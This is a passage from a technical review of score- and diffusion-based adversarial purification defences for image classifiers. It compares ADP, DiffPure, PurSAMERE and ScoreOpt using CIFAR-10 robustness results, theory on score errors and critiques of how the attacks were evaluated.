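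Lee and Kim also found that the purifier benefits from more denoising steps, especially when it adds fresh noise. Their design runs purification eight times, with 30 forward steps in each of the first four rounds, 50 in each of the next two and 125 in each of the last two. These correspond to noise levels of about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.21 on ADP's scale. Averaged over ten copies, the design scored 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure. Adversarially trained classifiers of the same architecture scored about 65% under the same attack.

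### How much the randomness is worth

Removing the fresh noise added at each step lowered accuracy by about 31 points in Nie and colleagues' test, but by much less in later tests that took gradients directly through the purifier. The later results suggest that fresh noise doesn't account for most of DiffPure's advantage. In the table, "random" means a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step (DDPM), and "deterministic" means one that adds noise only at the start (DDIM).

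| Test on CIFAR-10 | Random (%) | Deterministic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradient, AutoAttack | 70.64 | 39.86 |
| Lee and Kim, 100 forward steps, PGD with EOT | 44.77 | 37.15 |
| Lee and Kim, 200 forward steps, PGD with EOT | 50.43 | 51.29 |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with EOT | 47.27 | 42.19 |

In the tests without the adjoint method, fresh noise added five to eight points at ordinary noise levels and nothing measurable at 200 forward steps, where the starting noise is about 0.36. Much of the original 31-point gap therefore probably came from the adjoint gradient, which may work better on a smooth deterministic path than on a random one.

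Lee and Kim's deterministic purifier is also the closest thing to a diffusion-model version of ADP. It scored 37.15% with noise of 0.17 and 51.29% with noise of 0.36. ADP scored lower than both, at 33.48%, with an intermediate noise level of 0.25. Neither purifier adds fresh noise, so something else must explain ADP's lower score. Possible causes are its network, its lack of a known noise level, its step rule and the clipping of noisy pixels, but no published test separates their effects.

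Liu and colleagues also measured directly how much randomness hinders the attacker. When they attacked DiffPure with 20 steps of PGD, accuracy fell from 69.04% with one noise draw per step to 55.96% with ten. For their deterministic purifier, it fell almost as much, from 54.59% to 42.19%. The starting noise alone is evidently enough to make a gradient from a single draw unreliable.

In plots of the loss along different attack directions, the loss rises only gently along the direction an attacker finds by averaging over noise draws, but steeply along the one an attacker finds by knowing the draws in advance. An adversarially trained classifier resists attacks differently, since its loss stays fairly flat in every direction.

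The earlier experiment with known noise draws also limits how far we can trust the simple model above. In that model, the reverse SDE shrinks a perturbation by the factor k whether or not the attacker knows the noise, so a purifier with fresh noise should stay fairly robust even to an attacker who knows every draw. In the experiment, however, it lost most of its robustness. On real images, either the perturbation shrinks less than the model predicts, or what remains is still enough to fool the classifier.

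Liu and colleagues conclude that purifiers need training on attacks. Their method, adversarial denoising diffusion training, alternates between finding a perturbation that still fools a fixed classifier after one-step denoising and training the diffusion model to remove it. Between these steps, it reshapes the perturbation to look more like the Gaussian noise that diffusion training assumes. They report that this improved robustness across several diffusion purifiers and datasets. The method loses part of purification's original appeal, because training now involves both attacks and a classifier.

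### Errors in the score

The last difference is how the two methods respond to the small errors that the network's score estimates always contain. *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Langevin dynamics, which follows the score of one fixed density, with diffusion sampling, which follows a sequence of scores from heavy noise to light.

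Earlier work had shown that the error in a diffusion model's generated distribution grows at most in proportion to the average error in the score. This guarantee holds both for samplers that add fresh noise at each step and for deterministic ones. It requires a small average error across all noise levels, with each level's error measured on images noised to that level.

Cao and colleagues proved that Langevin dynamics has no comparable guarantee. Their first example is a Gaussian in d dimensions centred 7√d from the origin. Nearly all of its samples lie about √d from that centre. The score estimate is exact more than 5√d from the origin, but within 4√d it points back to the origin. Samples from the Gaussian almost never fall where the estimate is wrong, so the average error is exponentially small in d. Yet Langevin dynamics started near the origin stays trapped there for an exponentially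 long time.

In a 50-dimensional simulation with the centre 6√d away, the average error was zero to every digit shown. After 1,000 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the samples was 6.2 with the correct score and about 22,800 with the faulty one.

The trap resembles the situation of an attacked image, which also lies where the training noise almost never puts an image. The result applies most directly to purifiers that take Langevin steps at one noise level, such as MALADE or the weakest version in Nie and colleagues' comparison. ADP is closer to a deterministic diffusion sampler, because its network covers many noise levels and its noise falls over the steps. But the guarantee for diffusion sampling assumes a suitable sequence of steps, and no one has shown that ADP's ten steps, with noise levels estimated during the run, meet that condition.

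The guarantee also doesn't cover DiffPure under attack, because it assumes that the process starts from typical noisy images. DiffPure starts from an attacked image with noise added, which can still be ten standard deviations from typical in the direction the attacker chose. The advantage of diffusion sampling that Cao and colleagues describe is therefore proven only for generating images, though it may also hold for cleaning them.

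A second theorem concerns networks that memorise their training data. Cao and colleagues constructed a score that is accurate on average but pulls inward near each training example, so a walk that starts at a training example stays there. They also trained a network on 1,000 points, each repeated ten times to encourage memorisation. Langevin walks from the training points gave clearly worse samples than walks from fresh points for a single Gaussian target, and usually somewhat worse ones for a mixture of two. A test photograph is a fresh point for a purifier, which is the more favourable case. Cao and colleagues built the scores in their proofs by hand, and it is an open question whether ordinary training on photographs produces errors like the trap around the origin.

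## Does following the score lead back to the right image?

Even a perfect score gives only the direction in which the density of images rises fastest. A purifier that follows it also relies on the assumption that a more probable image near the attacked one will belong to the original class.

A score-based purifier could aim for the nearest density peak, which is an image that any small change makes less probable. It could also aim for the average of the plausible clean images, which Tweedie's formula estimates in one step, or for the original photograph that the attacker altered. These three targets can lie far apart. For example, if photographs followed a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation a in each of their 3,072 values, a typical photograph would be about 55a from the peak.

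### Climbing to the wrong peak

To illustrate PurSAMERE, Hoang and colleagues plot a one-dimensional density with two equal humps, centred at 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose each hump has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that cats lie around 0.25 and dogs around 0.75. The density has a valley between them at 0.5. An attacker shifts a cat from 0.42 to 0.52.

| Target | Starting from the clean value, 0.42 | Starting from the attacked value, 0.52 |
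|---|---|---|
| Nearest density peak | 0.25 (cat) | 0.75 (dog) |
| Average of plausible clean values, for noise of σ = 0.1 | 0.36 (cat) | 0.54 (dog) |
| Original value | 0.42 (cat) | 0.42 (cat) |

At 0.52 the score points toward higher values, so following it leads to the dogs. Getting back to 0.42 would mean moving against the score. The average is also on the dogs' side of the valley, the region with few clean images of either class. MALADE's class-conditional autoencoder was meant to prevent this kind of crossing.

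Following the score helps against an attacker who ignores the purifier. Suppose the classifier's boundary is slightly misplaced, at 0.45. Moving the cat from 0.42 to 0.46 then fools the classifier alone, but the score at 0.46 still points towards 0.25, so the purified image gets the right label. An attacker who knows about the purifier has to push the image across the valley. If the attacker can move an image by at most 0.10, this works for about 7% of cats.

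A score network can't have learned a density peak for a test photograph it has never seen, and the peaks it has learned may represent their classes poorly. If the density had a separate peak at every photograph, climbing would nearly always return to the right one, because an 8/255 attack moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74, while two CIFAR-10 images are typically around ten times that far apart. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, found that moving images towards the peaks for too many steps sharply lowered accuracy on both attacked and unattacked images.

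### Purified images are farther from the original

Successful purifiers don't return attacked images to the originals either. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, purified them with diffusion models and measured their Euclidean distance from the originals. The mean distance rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 with fresh noise at every step, and to 2.81 with noise only at the start. The images also became less similar to the originals in their local structure, so the extra distance was not just a harmless shift.

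Purification brought attacked images as a group closer to clean ones, as measured by Fréchet inception distance. But across purifiers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not reliably go with higher robustness. This weakens the argument that a purifier works because it moves images into more probable regions.

Yuezhang and Wei found a better predictor of robustness in how much a purifier contracts the space around an image. Many slightly altered versions of one photograph lay about 1.00 from their centre. After purification, they lay 3.28 from their centre if each version got different random noise, but only 0.24 if all got the same noise. So with fixed noise, the purifier sends all the versions to almost the same output, though that output is some way from the original. The stronger this contraction, the more robustness remained when the noise was fixed.

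Contraction preserves the correct label only if the shared output belongs to the right class. The analysis also suggests that diffusion models mainly shrink changes that lead away from realistic images, and largely preserve changes that turn one realistic image into another. An attack that makes the second kind of change is another example of the wrong-peak case, where following the score leads to an image of the wrong class.

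Good image restoration doesn't guarantee robustness. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) tested DiffBIR, a diffusion model for restoring damaged photographs, as a purifier. Accuracy was 94.20% on clean CIFAR-10 images but 23.44% under PGD with EOT.

A purifier could also aim for an image with a lower classification loss than the original. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, argue that an image can look like the original and still contain enough of the attack to change the predicted label. They reversed PGD so that each step lowers the classifier's loss on the true label. When they moved CIFAR-10 training images five such steps, an undefended classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 0.18% to 96.78%.

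That experiment used the true labels, which a purifier doesn't have. Yeh and colleagues therefore trained a denoiser to turn attacked images into these shifted images. Under BPDA, accuracy was 47.37% when the training target was the original image, 56.34% when it was one step beyond the original, 59.94% at three steps and 52.31% at seven. Training this denoiser requires labels, attacks and a classifier, none of which ADP's score network needs.

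### PurSAMERE: points where the score vanishes

PurSAMERE still uses density to guide purification but changes how the purifier searches for a density peak. Hoang and colleagues object that ADP only seeks points where the score is zero. The score is zero at a peak, but also in a valley and at a saddle point, where the density rises in some directions and falls in others. An imperfect network can also output zero where the true score is nonzero, which they call a spurious zero.

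The objection matters more for long runs than for ADP's usual ten updates. On a noisy image, the network's output has a norm of about 55, so ADP normally stops well before the score reaches zero. Small steps along the score tend to move away from a local minimum or saddle point of the density unless they start in exactly the wrong place. A spurious zero that attracts nearby images is a more serious risk, because more steps would bring the image closer to it.

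In place of the score's length, PurSAMERE minimises the expected reconstruction error:

R(x) = E‖x − D(x + σz)‖² / σ²

Here z is unit-variance noise and D is one denoising step by Tweedie's formula. To compute R, the purifier adds noise to a candidate image, denoises it and measures how far the result is from the candidate. This is essentially the loss that the score network was trained to lower on photographs. PurSAMERE keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image instead.

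For small σ, Hoang and colleagues show that

R(x) ≈ d + σ²‖g(x)‖² + 2σ² tr ∇g(x)

where d is the number of values in the image and g is the score. The first term is constant. The second is smallest where the score vanishes. The third adds up the curvature of the log density along every axis, so it is negative at a peak and positive in a valley.

In the example with cats and dogs, the score is zero at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With σ = 0.02, R is about 0.92 at the two peaks and 1.33 in the valley, so minimising R rules out the valley. Saddles are harder to exclude because, in 3,072 dimensions, a saddle where the density rises along one axis and falls along all the others can have almost the same total curvature as a peak. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the third term favours peaks but does not guarantee one.

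Nor does the new objective cure the wrong-peak problem. From 0.52, R falls towards 0.75, just as the density rises towards it.

#### The search

PurSAMERE uses Song and Ermon's published NCSNv2 and works through its 232 noise levels, from 50 down to 0.01. At each level it makes one update:

1. It adds four noise samples to the current image and computes the gradient of R with respect to the image.
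2. It moves a copy of the image a distance of 1.5 uphill, to where R should be worse, and computes the gradient again there.
3. It uses this second gradient to move the original copy downhill.
4. It brings the result back into the valid pixel range and within a fixed distance of the incoming image, between 2 and 3 in the experiments.

The uphill step makes the search favour flat minima, because a broad basin still slopes towards its bottom from 1.5 away, while a narrow dip caused by an error in the network has little effect on the gradient at that distance. The technique is called sharpness-aware minimisation, and developers normally apply it to a network's parameters during training.

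The step size should fall from 0.1 to 0.001 during the run. The formula in the printed algorithm makes it rise instead, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text.

PurSAMERE computes two gradients at each of 232 levels, using four samples per gradient, which takes 1,856 forward passes through the score network and as many backward passes. ADP needs 200 forward passes, so PurSAMERE is much slower.

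Hoang and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions the minimum of R approaches a density peak exponentially fast as σ shrinks. For example, the network must be piecewise linear, and the peak must lie well inside a single linear region where the log density curves downwards in every direction. They call these conditions idealised, since the real method stops at a positive noise level. The theorem also doesn't show whether the peak belongs to the original class.

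#### A deterministic defence under attack

PurSAMERE draws its noise from fixed seeds, so the same image always gives the same result. Its developers assume that the attacker knows the seeds. The attacker therefore doesn't need EOT and has nothing more to gain by learning the noise. In Liu and colleagues' tests, randomised purifiers lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew the noise.

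The attacks on CIFAR-10 used 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy for three limits on how far the purifier may move the image.

| Purification limit | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA, known seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

A longer BPDA attack, run for 200 steps on 1,000 images, reduced accuracy to 67.9% at the largest limit. It reduced accuracy to 63.9% when perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 1, and to 66.9% when the absolute pixel changes added up to at most 12.

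BPDA treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. Hoang and colleagues explain that clipping and repeated optimisation make the purifier hard to differentiate, and they describe the gradient as approximate. They still say that testing with known seeds gives a reliable lower bound on robust accuracy. Knowing the seeds strengthens the attack, but any attack gives only an upper bound.

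Their comparisons with other purifiers are also uneven. When the attacker knew the noise, Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 16.8% for a diffusion purifier that adds fresh noise at every step, 4.98% for one that adds noise only at the start, and 39.16% for their best version trained on attacks. But those attacks followed gradients through the purifier.

Hoang and colleagues quote a figure of 37.65% for ADP from *ADBM* (2024), which introduced another diffusion purifier, and label the attack BPDA with EOT. This figure is much closer to Lee and Kim's full-gradient result for ADP than to their BPDA result, so it almost certainly comes from a stronger attack than BPDA. Under BPDA, PurSAMERE's 67.9% is about the same as ADP's 66.91% and well below DiffPure's 81.45%.

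The classifiers also differ, because Hoang and colleagues trained theirs on both original and purified images, weighted equally, while ADP's was trained only on ordinary photographs. Some of PurSAMERE's accuracy may therefore come from training the classifier on purified images.

They report no full-gradient or query-based attack. SPSA would be a natural test, since no fresh noise would disturb its measurements and SPSA had already shown that ADP is weak without added noise.

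### ScoreOpt: optimising the image in a few steps

Zhang and colleagues had minimised nearly the same reconstruction error three years earlier. Their method, ScoreOpt, looks for an image that is probable in itself and also a plausible source of the attacked image. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | x_a) ∝ p(x) p(x_a | x)

where x_a is the attacked image. A pretrained diffusion model supplies the prior p(x), but nobody knows the distribution of attacks, p(x_a | x). The simplest version of ScoreOpt leaves that part out. It starts from x_a and minimises

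E‖D(x + σz) − x‖²

over random noise levels. At a single level, this is σ² times PurSAMERE's R. Minimising it for too long causes the drift towards peaks described above, in which the image gradually loses its content.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of holding the image back. One adds a penalty on the distance from the attacked image, λ‖x − x_a‖². This kept clean accuracy high but reduced robust accuracy a lot, as guidance did for GDMP, because it also pulls the attack back in. The other compares the two images after denoising:

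‖D(x + σz₁) − D(x_a + σz₂)‖²

where z₁ and z₂ are separate noise draws. Denoising should already have removed some of the attack from the second image, so the pull towards it is less harmful. With this term, both clean and robust accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing, and there was no weight λ to tune. For short runs, the simple version also gave satisfactory results and ran faster, so stopping early can be enough to keep the image close to the input.

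#### Noise levels and steps

DiffPure goes through a list of noise levels from high to low, but ScoreOpt draws a new level at random for each update from a chosen range, such as 0.40 to 0.60 (probably 0.20 to 0.30 on ADP's scale). Zhang and colleagues avoid high levels because high noise destroys the image's content.

ScoreOpt has two versions. ScoreOpt-O updates the image itself, while ScoreOpt-N adds noise to the image, optimises the noisy copy and finishes with one denoising step. In most CIFAR-10 tests, ScoreOpt-N used a single fixed noise level. Both versions take 3 to 20 steps. Each step takes about twice as long as a diffusion purification step because ScoreOpt computes a gradient through the network. However, about five ScoreOpt steps gave better results than nearly 100 ordinary denoising steps.

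#### Results against ADP

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, using a WideResNet-28-10 and a limit of 8/255. The ADP results under SPSA and BPDA come from Yoon and colleagues.

| Attack | ADP | ScoreOpt |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, 1,280 queries | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.01 | 90.59 |
| PGD with EOT | 37.27 | 67.68 |

The 11-point lead under SPSA is weak evidence of greater robustness. ScoreOpt draws fresh noise at every step, and noise makes SPSA unreliable. ScoreOpt also uses a newer diffusion model, so a better network may account for part of the lead.

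The settings also changed with the attack, from five steps at a noise level of 0.50 for BPDA to 20 steps at 0.25 for PGD. A deployed purifier would have to use one setting against every attacker. ScoreOpt-N's accuracy under BPDA stayed between 89% and 92% at other noise levels, but BPDA is the weaker of the two attacks.

The PGD row matters most, but the attacks in it used different kinds of gradient for the two purifiers. An attacker can differentiate exactly through ADP, but doing so through 20 ScoreOpt steps requires differentiating through gradients of a large network. For ScoreOpt, Zhang and colleagues instead used the gradient of a single denoising step. They checked this substitute on a version of ScoreOpt with one optimisation step, where the attack succeeded 50.98% of the time with either the exact gradient or the substitute.

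That check is weak evidence about 20 purification steps, because small errors in an approximate gradient compound along a chain of updates, as they did when BPDA was used against ADP. The attack's success rate fell from about 51% with one purification step to about 32% with 20. The extra steps may have made the purifier more robust, or they may have made the substitute gradient worse, and we can't tell which from the published results. The attack also used only 20 PGD steps, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's test of ADP.

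No later paper appears to have attacked the full 20-step version with exact gradients. Its 67.68% is therefore the best available upper bound, though probably a loose one.

### What the two methods keep from ADP

Like ADP, ScoreOpt uses only a few updates, a separately trained score network and an ordinary classifier. PurSAMERE also uses a separately trained score network, but it needs many more updates and a classifier trained partly on purified images. Both methods differ from ADP in what the purifier optimizes and when it stops.

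| | ADP | ScoreOpt | PurSAMERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity improved | Density, by steps along the network's output | Reconstruction error at random or fixed noise levels | Reconstruction error at falling noise levels, with a preference for flat minima |
| Updates | About ten on each of ten copies | Three to 20 | 232 |
| End of the run | Set number of steps or a threshold | Set number of steps | Last noise level |
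| Limit on drift from the input | Short run | Short run, with an optional term that compares denoised images | Maximum Euclidean distance of 2 to 3 |

None of these changes gives the purifier the image's original class. In the cat and dog example, both methods would still leave the attacked cat on the dogs' side of the valley. PurSAMERE's distance limit would not prevent this, because the attacked value has already crossed the valley before the search begins.
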